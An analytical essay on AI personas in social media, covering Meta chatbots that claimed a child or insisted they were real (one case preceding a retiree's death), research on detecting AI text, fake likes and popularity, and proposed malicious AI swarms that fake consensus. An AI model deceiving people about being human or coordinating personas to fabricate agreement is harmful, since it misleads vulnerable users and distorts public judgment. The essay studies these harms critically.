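Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called the essay alarmist, and Dennett's claim that counterfeit people are the most dangerous artifacts in history is hard to defend in a world with nuclear weapons. But his argument doesn't depend on that claim, because even moderate damage to trust could justify a ban on passing counterfeit people off as real.

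Defenders of AI characters can reply that role-play is not deception. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed describing a chatbot as playing a character. This lets people use ordinary words such as "believes" and "wants" for the character without crediting the model with human traits. Any deception is then only apparent, just as an actor playing Iago lies to Othello without deceiving the audience. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* explains that saying "LaMDA is in pain" about Google's chatbot is acceptable if it is short for "within the LaMDA fiction, LaMDA is in pain".

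By the same reasoning, Liv had two children within the fiction, and Meta did not lie about them any more than Conan Doyle lied about Watson. A defender could add that a character who keeps interrupting the story to say she isn't real would be a poor one, and that adults can decide for themselves whether to spend time with an invented friend.

This is a good defence of a character whom people have chosen to talk to, but it works less well in a public feed. Shanahan and colleagues recommended a way to describe chatbots, which doesn't settle where a company may put one. Role-play between people is also a joint activity. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) gives the example of Roberta and Callum, who play a ruthless queen and a bard in Dungeons & Dragons. They share an imagined scene, and both try to keep it going. Someone who scrolls past a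 video of two children walking into school hasn't joined a role-play.

Searle's account partly supports Meta, because it makes fiction depend on the author's intention, and Meta may have intended its characters as fiction. But Searle also describes a contract between author and reader about which commitments the story suspends. A post could therefore count as fiction and still mislead a reader who didn't know about the contract.

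Dennett and the defenders of role-play disagree less than their language suggests. Both can accept that a character is not a counterfeit person if everyone recognises it as a character. They disagree about people who have seen a label saying that the character is invented. If the intentional stance is as hard to resist as Dennett thought, these people may still let the character influence them as a friend would. A defender of role-play would reply that readers of novels are also influenced by characters they know are invented.

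### A child in the New York City schools

In April 2024, a parent asked a private Facebook group about programmes for "2e" children, who are academically gifted and also have a disability. The group had tens of thousands of members interested in New York City schools. 404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* reports that the top-ranked comment came from Meta's assistant, Meta AI. The assistant began, "I have a child who is also 2e", then praised the teachers at the Anderson School, a real public school, and said it had heard mixed reviews of another programme.

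Group members challenged the comment. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the chatbot then apologised and wrote that it was a large language model without experiences or children, and the comments later disappeared. An apology expresses regret, so speech-act theory would count this one as sincere only if the model regretted something. The apology still withdrew the claim, so it worked as a retraction.

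The same report describes a forum near Boston where people swap things they no longer want. One user posted a list of items they were looking for, and exactly an hour later the assistant offered a "gently used" Canon camera and a nearly new portable air conditioner, neither of which existed. The timing matches Facebook's help page, which said the assistant would answer a question in a group if someone invited it or if nobody replied within an hour. Group administrators could turn it off. Meta said the technology was new and might not always return the response the company intended.

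Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities and AI ethics, called both replies lies in an essay for The Conversation. They were false, but a lie requires a speaker who doesn't believe what they say, and it's unclear whether the model believed or disbelieved anything. A language model produces likely continuations of text, and when a parent asks whether anyone has experience with a 2e child, a likely answer begins "I have a child who is also 2e".

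The fiction defence is weak here because Meta AI was a plain assistant with no character to play, and nobody at Meta had written a child into its profile. On the other hand, the account's name identified it as an AI, and at least some readers noticed. Neither report describes a parent who chose a school because of the comment. The case shows that a model can produce false testimony without being instructed to, so a company can't prevent it simply by leaving life stories out of its assistant's profile.

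### Big sis Billie

A persona's claim to be real had far more serious consequences in March 2025. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey who had a stroke in 2017 and had recently suffered bouts of confusion. He had been talking on Facebook Messenger to "Big sis Billie", a version of Kendall Jenner's character that Meta had kept available in private messages, with a picture of a different woman.

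The exchange ran to about a thousand words. Wongbandue first addressed Billie as a sister and never asked for romantic role-play. Billie's messages turned romantic anyway, professing feelings "beyond just sisterly love" and proposing to meet in person. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. One reply was "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked for an address, the chatbot gave him one in New York, with a door code.

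His wife and children tried to stop him from going. On the evening of 25 March he set off for the train with a suitcase, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people.

Meta had disclosed that Billie was an AI, with a notice at the top of the chat that the messages were AI-generated and the letters "AI" in small type under Billie's name. But the first few messages pushed the notice off the screen. The profile picture had a blue tick beside it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. Wongbandue's inbox listed the chat just above his conversations with family and friends.

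A character who insists on being real can be defended as fiction if both sides are playing, but that defence fails once a person sincerely asks and gets a false reply. In the Dungeons & Dragons game, Callum could stop and ask whether Roberta is really angry, and Roberta would answer as herself. Wongbandue was also asking outside the fiction, because he was deciding whether to travel to meet someone. Nobody behind Billie could drop the role, and the software answered in character. Whether companies should forbid such answers is a separate question of design.

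The family gave Reuters the transcript, so the exchange is well documented. His daughter thought he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. That is plausible, although nobody can know. We can also infer little from one man with a damaged memory about how often personas deceive people.

Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages that Reuters saw, did not restrict them from claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings, as Billie had done. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter tested Billie and other Meta personas. They still often proposed meeting in person and assured the reporter that they were real.

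### Whether people can tell

An unlabelled persona can mislead people who don't recognise AI writing. Even before the current generation of models, experiments had cast doubt on whether people could reliably recognise it. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions of the kind people write for dating, job and lodging sites. The participants could not tell which ones AI had written.

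They tended to take first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although these features were unreliable. Someone who wanted a model to pass for human could ask it to use more of them, and a persona that chats about its children would use all three. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), which reviews other work on detection, reports that readers also wrongly rely on wordiness and grammatical errors.

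People can mistake an AI persona for a human even when they can question and test it in conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI model at the same time, then decided which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Without those instructions, they picked it 36% of the time. Much of the model's success therefore came from playing a character, as AI users run by social platforms also do.

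Some readers do much better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, asked five such people to judge 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong about only one. They were paid to read whole articles carefully, though, and a two-line comment under a photograph contains far less evidence. Practice evidently helps, but a platform can't assume that its users have had any, or that detection skills learned on the models of 2025 still work on newer ones.

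### What suspicion does to real people

People who can't tell AI writing from human writing will sometimes suspect the wrong person. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) tested how this suspicion affects trust in three experiments with profiles of Airbnb hosts. Participants rated how trustworthy each host seemed from the profile. Some believed that an AI had written the profiles, and others believed that the hosts had. People had written all of them, according to MIT Media Lab slides on the study.

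Participants who thought that AI had written every profile trusted the hosts about as much as participants who thought it had written none. Trust fell only among participants who believed the set was mixed, and it fell for the hosts whose profiles were labeled or suspected as AI-written. Jakesch and colleagues named this the Replicant Effect. One possible explanation is that readers compare the hosts with each other. If readers believe that all the hosts used AI, they learn nothing about any particular host from it, but in a mixed set the hosts who used AI may seem to have made less effort or to have something to hide.

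This experiment bears directly on spillover, because a network that hosts both people and personas is a mixed set by design. Humans had also written all the profiles that participants distrusted. But the participants took the hosts to be real and wondered only whether they might have had help with their writing. Doubt about whether a person exists could well reduce trust in them more.

The effect also varies with the setting. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports that AI made no difference to how people perceived texts. It also describes an earlier experiment with emails in which trust fell as the stated role of AI grew. It adds that people choosing somewhere to stay on Airbnb may judge AI differently from people on a social network, because Airbnb is a business.

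*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* later examined suspicions that readers formed themselves, using three online experiments in which participants judged profiles of fictional freelance writers. When participants suspected a freelancer of using AI, they rated the writing lower and were less willing to hire the freelancer. The study found only some support for the idea that this harms certain demographic groups more than others.

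Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people chat online, some of whom could send "smart replies", short answers that software suggests. People rated partners who actually used more of these replies as more cooperative, but they thought worse of partners they suspected of using them.

In all these experiments, people suspected someone of getting help from AI, but some social media users now suspect that other accounts have no person behind them at all. Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, analysed 254 comments on 41 videos from Sora, OpenAI's service for making and sharing AI videos. Several commenters doubted that the others were real people. One wrote, "I'm convinced all of these comments are bots", and another thought that half the profiles looked generated.

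Sora users often suspected bots because the comments were so alike. This is weak evidence, because people who have just watched the same exploding bottle tend to write the same thing about it. Sora is also unusual because everyone there knows the videos are artificial, so users probably doubt the audience more readily than they would on a site full of family photographs. The study used only the comments and did not establish who wrote them, so some of the suspected bots may have been bots.

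## Popularity counts when some users are synthetic

Sora users could look for signs of bots in the wording of comments, but likes have no wording to check, and a total of 5,000 likes doesn't show who gave them.

Popularity is how many people chose something by buying it, following it or pressing a button to approve of it. A popularity count is the total that a site displays, and it is only evidence of popularity. Readers who see 5,000 likes on a post tend to infer that about 5,000 people liked it, and then that it is probably good. The first inference fails if some of the likes came from accounts with no person behind them. The second can fail even if every like came from a person, because people who see that a post is popular may like it partly for that reason.

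### Four ways into a count

People can follow or like an AI persona. If the followers of Weibo's Comment Robert are people, its follower count correctly measures the bot's popularity and misleads only readers who think the bot is a person.

A persona can also like posts or follow accounts, and readers take the totals as counts of people. If personas supplied a fifth of the likes on every post, readers could still tell which posts were more popular, because every total would be inflated in proportion. Uneven likes are more misleading, because they can change which post looks more popular. A post with 5,000 likes, 2,000 of them from personas, looks more popular than a post with 3,500 likes from people, although 500 fewer people liked it. Personas meant to encourage quiet users would spread their likes unevenly by design. Twenty likes from them would raise a post from 3 likes to 23, but would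 make no visible difference to a post with 5,000.

Personas can also influence the ranking system, the software that decides which posts people see and in what order. Ranking systems commonly treat comments and likes as signs of interest, so a persona's comment may move a post up the feed. More people may then see the post and like it, so a persona can raise the like count without liking the post itself.

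Finally, a company can include personas in the user totals it publishes. Meta (2026) reported an average of 3.60 billion daily active people across its apps in June 2026. A million personas would add less than 0.03% to that figure. But on a new network, a few thousand invented members could make an empty site look busy to advertisers and investors.

### Eight versions of the same music chart

The best-known experiment on how popularity leads to more popularity is *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), which involved no fake accounts. Its 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. They rated each song they played and could then download it. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw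 how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

Salganik and colleagues randomly divided the visitors who saw download counts among eight "worlds". Each world had the same songs, all starting from zero downloads, and its visitors saw only the downloads made in that world. This gave the researchers eight independent outcomes for the same songs. They measured a song's quality by how often visitors who saw no counts downloaded it.

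They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, every visitor saw the songs in a random order, and some also saw download counts. In the second, visitors who saw counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. In both versions, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among visitors who saw no counts. A song's share also varied more from one world to another than between random halves of the group without counts. Both effects were stronger when the songs were ranked.

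Salganik and colleagues found that quality still mattered. The songs people chose most without seeing any counts seldom flopped when counts were shown, and the ones they chose least seldom became hits, but a song in between could finish almost anywhere. A listener who saw only one of the eight charts could not have known how differently a decent song had done in the other seven.

Each world had about 700 visitors, most of whom downloaded nothing. In the first version, the average song finished with about 17 downloads per world, so a few early visitors could give a song a noticeable lead.

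The comparison between the two versions is weaker evidence than the comparison within each, because the versions ran one after the other and drew different crowds (36% of visitors to the first were female, compared with 74% of visitors to the second). Salganik and colleagues doubted that this affected the results much. They also expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics, than in their experiment.

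### One fake vote

In *Social influence bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effect of fake votes on a news site where readers voted comments up or down. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers gave some comments one fake up-vote as soon as they appeared, gave others one fake down-vote, and left most alone for comparison.

A fake up-vote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to vote it up, and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. Fake down-votes attracted more down-votes, but also up-votes from readers who seemed to be correcting them, and the two cancelled out. MIT News reports that fake up-votes raised ratings on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, "fun" or general news.

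A fake vote might simply have attracted more generous voters. In the *Science* paper on social influence bias (Taylor, 2013), the team checked for this by following the same users over time and found little evidence of it. The fake votes prompted more voting overall, but they also changed how people voted.

The site listed comments by time, so an extra vote didn't move a comment up the page, and readers were responding to the number itself. Reddit, by contrast, shows highly rated items first. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) gave random votes to Reddit posts and comments over several months from September 2013. Four days after voting, they recorded each score and subtracted their own vote. They studied 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, and did not vote on about a third of them.

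On Reddit, one fake up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average and made the post about 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points. An up-vote on a comment had no significant effect on its average score. Fake down-votes lowered final scores by about 5% for posts and 37% for comments, so readers don't correct unfair down-votes on every site. A few posts get enormous scores, which makes averages unreliable, but up-votes also helped posts in tests that are less sensitive to extreme scores.

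The two experiments had different results for comments, and it isn't clear why. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, so many comments in busy threads may have had few readers to influence. The safest conclusion is that one early vote can matter, but how much depends on the site and the kind of content. People also seem to underestimate this influence. In a survey that Glenski and Weninger cite, Reddit users said social influence had little effect on how they voted.

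### How a small lead grows

Visible like counts and ranking reinforce each other. An early like on a post makes the next reader slightly more likely to add another. The ranking system then moves the post up, so more people see it. Even if they are no more impressed than earlier readers, there are more of them, so the post collects likes faster and stays on top.

Ranking alone can do this, as an invented example shows. Two new posts, A and B, have no likes until a persona likes A. Each hour, the site puts the post with more likes at the top, where 300 people see it during that hour, while 100 see the other. One in ten people who see A like it. The table shows the likes after five hours for different levels of B's appeal.

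| Share of viewers who like B | Likes for A | Likes for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, the same as A | 151 | 50 |
| 20% | 151 | 100 |
| 40% | 71 | 520 |

If the posts are equally appealing, a single like from a persona leaves A with three times as many likes as B. If B is twice as appealing, it still finishes behind, because A gains 30 likes an hour at the top while B gains 20 below it. If B had started at the top, it would have finished with 300 likes to A's 50. The top place has three times as many viewers, so B can overtake A only if it is more than three times as appealing. If it is four times as appealing, it overtakes A in the first hour.

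Quality therefore limits a push most when items differ greatly in quality and the top place isn't much more visible than the others. This fits the music experiment, where the very best and worst songs were less affected than the rest. Real ranking systems also consider a post's age and each reader's interests, which can weaken an early lead. But a company that runs personas could supply far more than one like.

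### Plenty of replies, few owners

Signs of popularity can also conflict with each other. *Manufactured Authenticity* (Long and Huang, 2026) studied Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a cryptocurrency token in seconds and offer it for sale. Most of these tokens have no business behind them, so buyers look for signs that other people are interested, such as replies and early purchases.

Long and Huang collected data on 996,834 tokens launched between January 2024 and April 2026 from 50,895 wallets, the accounts that hold cryptocurrency. Each wallet had launched at least 15 tokens. The researchers used software to sort the wallets into four groups by how fast they launched tokens, how often they left the description blank, how much they relied on stock promotional phrases and how often they reused a description. The fastest group launched a median of 29 tokens per active day. Another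 relied heavily on stock phrases, such as "Welcome to the future of". A third launched tokens more slowly, often with no description. The researchers called the fourth group "organic-style" because its descriptions were the most varied.

About 72% of the tokens with stock descriptions received at least one reply, compared with 70% of the organic-style tokens. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, so a reply is almost no help in telling which of the two groups a token belongs to.

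Ownership differed more. Long and Huang sampled 1,000 tokens from each group and measured how concentrated ownership was among each token's largest holders, using an index that reaches 10,000 when one wallet owns everything. The median was 1,818 for organic-style tokens, equivalent to about five or six equal owners. It was 3,115, or roughly three equal owners, for the slower group that often left descriptions blank, yet 60% of that group's tokens had received a reply.

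This is evidence that visible activity can be a poor guide to how many people have bought in, but much weaker evidence that anyone faked the activity. Long and Huang observed wallets, not people, and couldn't tell which ones used AI or automation. Tokens with more stock phrases attracted more replies, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for launch month, description length and whether the token had an image. They also didn't test what buyers concluded from the replies.

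### Bought likes

Fake engagement is cheap, and platforms remove only some of it. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) tested this in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. Between September and November 2025, they set up 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and paid commercial sellers to promote them. For a few hundred euros at most, they received about 38,000 likes, 28,000 views, 18,000 comments and 16,000 shares from 30,011 fake accounts. They then checked how much of the engagement remained after four weeks and how many of those accounts were gone after five.

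| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement remaining |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

(The study gives both figures for TikTok, one in a table and the other in the text.)

On average, the platforms removed 50% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. But deleting an account doesn't necessarily delete its likes. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place. Bluesky removed over half the accounts but none of the engagement. Totals on either site may therefore include likes from deleted accounts.

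The experiment used only a few posting accounts per platform, and the results could differ for other sellers or for political content. It also concerns third-party bots, which a platform has to find before it can remove them. A platform already knows which personas are its own, so failing to catch bought likes doesn't justify counting those personas. Fake followers are still sold, even though some laws now prohibit it.

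### Labels and totals

Labelling a platform-operated persona as AI is a reasonable way to keep its follower count from misleading people, because the label and the count appear on the same profile. This doesn't work for the likes that the persona gives, because a total of 5,000 likes looks the same whether 50 or 2,000 of them came from labelled accounts. On a site that lists who liked a post, a reader could check each account for a label, but at five seconds per account this would take about seven hours.

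Instagram labels AI-generated profiles. Hutchinson quotes the company's explanation that people dislike "seeing a profile that seems human, only to find out later" that the person in it is AI-generated. People might well feel the same about likes that seem human, but the label describes a profile, and someone looking at the number of likes on another person's post doesn't see it.

A platform that runs AI personas can leave them out of its popularity counts. It could prevent them from liking and following, or ignore their likes when it adds up the total. It could also show separate totals for people and synthetic accounts. None of this requires bot detection, although bought likes and other outside bots would remain.

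It is unclear whether any platform does this. Meta states in a 2026 filing that it calculates its user numbers from internal data on "the activity of user accounts", which doesn't settle whether an account run by Meta's own AI would count as a user. Outsiders can't tell from the totals, so they would have to rely on a statement from the company.

Removing a persona's like later does not undo its effect. In the example with posts A and B, suppose the posts are equally good and the site subtracts the persona's like after five hours. A still has 150 likes and B has 50, all from people. Glenski and Weninger's results for Reddit show the same problem, because the 11% increase is what remained after they had subtracted their own vote. A company that wanted to keep its personas from distorting popularity would have to leave their likes out of the displayed number and the ranking system from the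 start.

The effect of comments is harder to exclude, because people respond to what a comment says. Weibo posts drew more likes when the bot Comment Robert commented on them, and subtracting the bot's own activity wouldn't remove the likes people gave after it commented. Those likes record real choices, so the count is accurate, but someone comparing two posts by their totals wouldn't know that a bot's comment had helped one of them.

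## Apparent consensus when many voices have one source

Consensus is the extent to which people with a view on a question hold the same view. A post can be popular even when there is little consensus, as when one about a planned bypass gets 5,000 likes and 5,000 angry replies. Readers usually have to infer consensus from the comments they happen to see, and the level of agreement they infer is the apparent consensus.

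Agreement is strong evidence only if the voices are independent. Suppose ten gardeners who have never met report that a tomato variety resists blight. If each has grown it, they would have to make ten separate mistakes to all be wrong, but if they all read it in the same seed catalogue, one mistake in the catalogue would be enough.

### Counting independent voices

A standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent voices that would carry as much information as a correlated crowd:

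effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of voices and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0, one person's mistake doesn't help predict anyone else's, and when it is 1, everyone makes the same mistakes.

The formula comes from comparing the accuracy of two averages. Suppose each gardener estimates how many kilos of tomatoes a plant will yield, and the errors have variance σ². The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m, so it becomes more accurate as m grows. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of n estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

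For 100 personas with ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 100/50.5, or 1.98, so they carry about as much information as two independent people. Adding more personas adds little information, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

| Correlation between errors | 10 voices | 100 voices | 1,000 voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
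| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Correlated voices can also outweigh independent ones. Suppose ten independent growers have given estimates and the forum's owner adds 100 personas with ρ = 0.5. A reader who could tell the personas from the growers and weight them properly would have the equivalent of about 12 independent estimates. Giving all 110 equal weight reduces that to 2.4, so the reader would do better with the ten growers alone. This generously assumes that each persona is as accurate as a grower. The 0.5 is illustrative, since the true correlation would depend on the model, the question and the instructions.

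### Why personas err together

Personas that run on the same model share its training data, so they tend to use the same facts and phrases. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a game where players describe an abstract shape. Before any interaction, the AI agents' descriptions were far more alike than the human players'.

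A shared owner makes the personas' claims more correlated, because one company decides what information they all receive, which topics they discuss and what they must avoid. If the company also wants replies, the personas will all lean towards claims that attract replies, whether or not those claims are the best supported.

An operator can tell half its personas to argue with the other half. The personas will then disagree, but if the model behind them gives the wrong dose for a drug, a persona that recommends the drug and one that warns against it may both repeat the error. A 50:50 split among the personas is also not evidence of how people's opinions divide, because the operator chose it.

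AI users assigned to dissent may still conform. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), researchers gave 80% of the AI agents in a group a private objection to some policy and told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in". In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 30 scenarios, conformity ranged from 55% to 65% for groups of 10 to 40 agents. This is unsurprising given the instruction to fit in, but a company that wants likeable personas might well give a similar instruction.

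Human voices can also become less independent when people use the same model to edit their posts. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulated real social networks in which some users had Google's Gemma model edit their posts. The average opinion on abortion started negative and became more positive as more users adopted the editor, because Gemma's edits leaned positive. Proof-of-personhood schemes, which check that each account belongs to a different human, would not remove this correlation.

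### Why people go along with a majority

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch put people in groups whose other members were secretly working for him, and asked them to compare the lengths of lines. When the others all gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with it in 37% of trials on average, according to *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026). Even one dissenter made them much less likely to conform.

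Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people follow others because they think the others are probably right, from normative conformity, in which they follow to be accepted or to avoid trouble. The effective number matters only for informational conformity, since being the odd one out among 100 voices can be uncomfortable even if they all have one source.

Conformity also depends on who the majority are. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a 1990 version of Asch's experiment in which public conformity was 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and 8% when it belonged to another. An AI persona with a home town, a religion or children at the local school may therefore put more pressure to conform on people who share those traits than a plain assistant would.

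Conformity can hide what a group thinks. In pluralistic ignorance, most members privately reject a view but believe that the others accept it. For example, when a lecturer asks if everyone has understood and nobody raises a hand, each confused student concludes that the rest are following. Twenty AI personas praising a forum's new rules could similarly lead members who dislike the rules to believe that the others accept them.

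The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described how apparent consensus can reinforce itself, in a theory that Montgomery College's *Spiral of Silence* dates to 1974. People who fear isolation watch what others say about a controversial question. Those who sense that their side is losing speak less, which makes it look smaller and silences more of its supporters. A confident minority can come to dominate public discussion this way. The theory concerns what people are willing to say, so a view can disappear from a forum without anyone changing their mind.

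### How few bots might tip the balance

Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, simulated the spiral of silence on a computer. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, reused the simulation's rules for behaviour and described them in detail. Each simulated person, or agent, is for or against something and never changes sides. Each agent also has a fixed willingness to self-censor and a level of confidence that rises and falls. An agent speaks when its confidence exceeds its willingness to self-censor, and otherwise stays silent.

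In each round, an agent counts the neighbours who openly agree with it and those who openly disagree, ignoring those who stay silent. Its confidence changes according to the difference between the two counts, divided by their sum.

Suppose an agent has four neighbours speaking on its side and four on the other. The result is (4 − 4)/8, or 0, so its confidence doesn't change. If two bots join the other side, the result falls to (4 − 6)/10, or −0.2. If this leads one of the agent's allies to fall silent, the result drops further to (3 − 6)/9, or −0.33, and the ally's silence also puts pressure on others.

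Ross and colleagues found that bots making up 2–4% of a network, or about 10 to 20 accounts in a group of 500, could be enough to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases. The two sides start out equal, so each should win about half the time without bots. An increase to two-thirds is a real advantage, but it is far from control.

The result applies to a highly polarised setting and depends on the density of the network and the bots' position in it. A platform can influence that position by recommending its own personas to as many people as it likes. But the simulated agents treat every neighbour's voice alike, while real people can ignore an account they think is a bot.

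The original network also lacked the separate communities that most real networks have. When Cabrera and colleagues divided 1,000 agents into communities, a minority view was more likely to survive in networks with more, smaller communities. Connecting the communities more closely made it easier for one side to fall silent everywhere. Cabrera and colleagues warn against applying their results where fewer than about 30% of people hold the minority view.

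A different model produced almost the opposite result about where bots are most effective. In a simulation of how beliefs spread, Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, found that bots with few contacts and infrequent messages could spread their views further than busy, well-connected ones. A busy bot changed its contacts' views so much that their friends stopped listening to them, whereas a quieter one left those friendships intact. This model concerns persuasion, while the earlier one concerns silence. Both are better evidence that a small number of bots could matter than of how many a real network would need.

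### The argument about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI could make fabricated consensus cheap and hard to detect. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memory and pursue shared goals while varying what they say. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

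Older botnets could be detected because they posted the same words at the same time. A swarm of AI accounts could put one message in the local slang of a parents' group, a hunting forum and a church page, then like its own posts. Someone who saw such different people seem to agree would reasonably take it as strong evidence, even though one operator ran all the accounts. Schroeder and colleagues add that crowds often judge well only because their members judge independently, so a swarm could damage collective judgment as well as mislead individuals.

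They label much of this as projection. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) update the assessment to October 2026 in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*.

| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| AI models write varied, persuasive text cheaply | Evidence, much of it from laboratory studies |
| One operator runs thousands of personas that coordinate and adapt with little oversight | Forecast. The components exist, but there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale |
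| The personas make one view look like the majority in many communities | Forecast for swarms, although simpler botnets have repeated messages to simulate agreement |
| Readers treat the voices as independent and move towards them | Partial evidence from short experiments with small groups |
| Public debate suffers lasting harm | Forecast, which depends on how platforms are designed and what they reward |

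The 2026 paper predicts that mixed teams of people and AI will come first, with people supplying local knowledge and AI supplying volume. It also notes that journalists, election monitors and officials who use social media to gauge the public mood might mistake a synthetic consensus for national opinion. A campaign could then affect decisions without persuading many ordinary readers.

Critics can point to Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that AI could overcome the cost and slowness of an operation run by people. This is a good reply if the operation failed because it reached too few people, but not if the people who saw the posts were hard to persuade.

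Voices in a discussion lose their independence when one platform runs many of them, even though its personas are not a malicious swarm and it may only want livelier threads.

### Do people conform to groups they know are artificial?

*If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) lists some earlier experiments in which people conformed to a group of robots and others in which they did not. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one in which children conformed but adults tended to resist.

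In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) told participants they would discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents, and analysed the answers of 93 people. The arguments were the same however many agents made them. When the agents disagreed with participants, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it.

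Participants felt more pressure to agree when several agents opposed them. One who had faced five compared them to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". But participants did not report relying more on the agents' information. Song and colleagues suggest that people see several agents as one system repeating itself. If so, participants gave the agreement less weight as evidence, much as they should under the formula, but still felt pressure to go along with it.

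Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one, perhaps because participants resented the obvious pressure. Each condition had only about 30 people, and three agents clearly outperformed a single agent on only one of the two topics. This is decent evidence that a group of agents can sway people who know the agents are AI, but poor evidence about the ideal group size.

Tsuchiya and Baba studied questions with right answers. Across their experiments, 348 people predicted a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They made a first guess, read advice they knew came from AI, and then decided. The table shows the results when three AIs gave advice.

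| Task | Switched to the AIs' answer when all three agreed | Switched to the majority when one dissented | Kept a correct answer when all three were wrong | Kept a correct answer when two were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more willing to keep their own answer, much as a dissenter did in Asch's experiments. Following unanimous advice was often sensible, and it made people more accurate on the reoffending and dating tasks. But when the AIs were all wrong, people abandoned most of their correct answers. Presenting the AIs as more human-like did not, on average, increase the pressure to conform.

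The researchers in this experiment chose separate statistical models as the AIs because they differed in individual cases, so the AIs were probably more independent than personas that share one language model would be. Even so, five AIs did not make people significantly more accurate than one, although three did on the income and dating tasks.

The order in which voices agree can also matter. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. On factual questions, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant from the start. When one agent dissented and the other two came to agree with it one at a time, participants' confidence rose later but lasted, as though each change of mind were new evidence. When the agents sounded scripted, some people suspected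 coordination and became more attached to their original view.

In Chen and colleagues' description game, people did not know which players were AI. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds in random pairs, describing the same abstract shape and trying to match their partners' wording. With three agents in the group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in all-human groups. With eight agents, they were 23% less alike, because neither side fully adapted to the other. With 18, agreement recovered, but around the agents' wording. Groups led by people settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit", while those led by agents settled on words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

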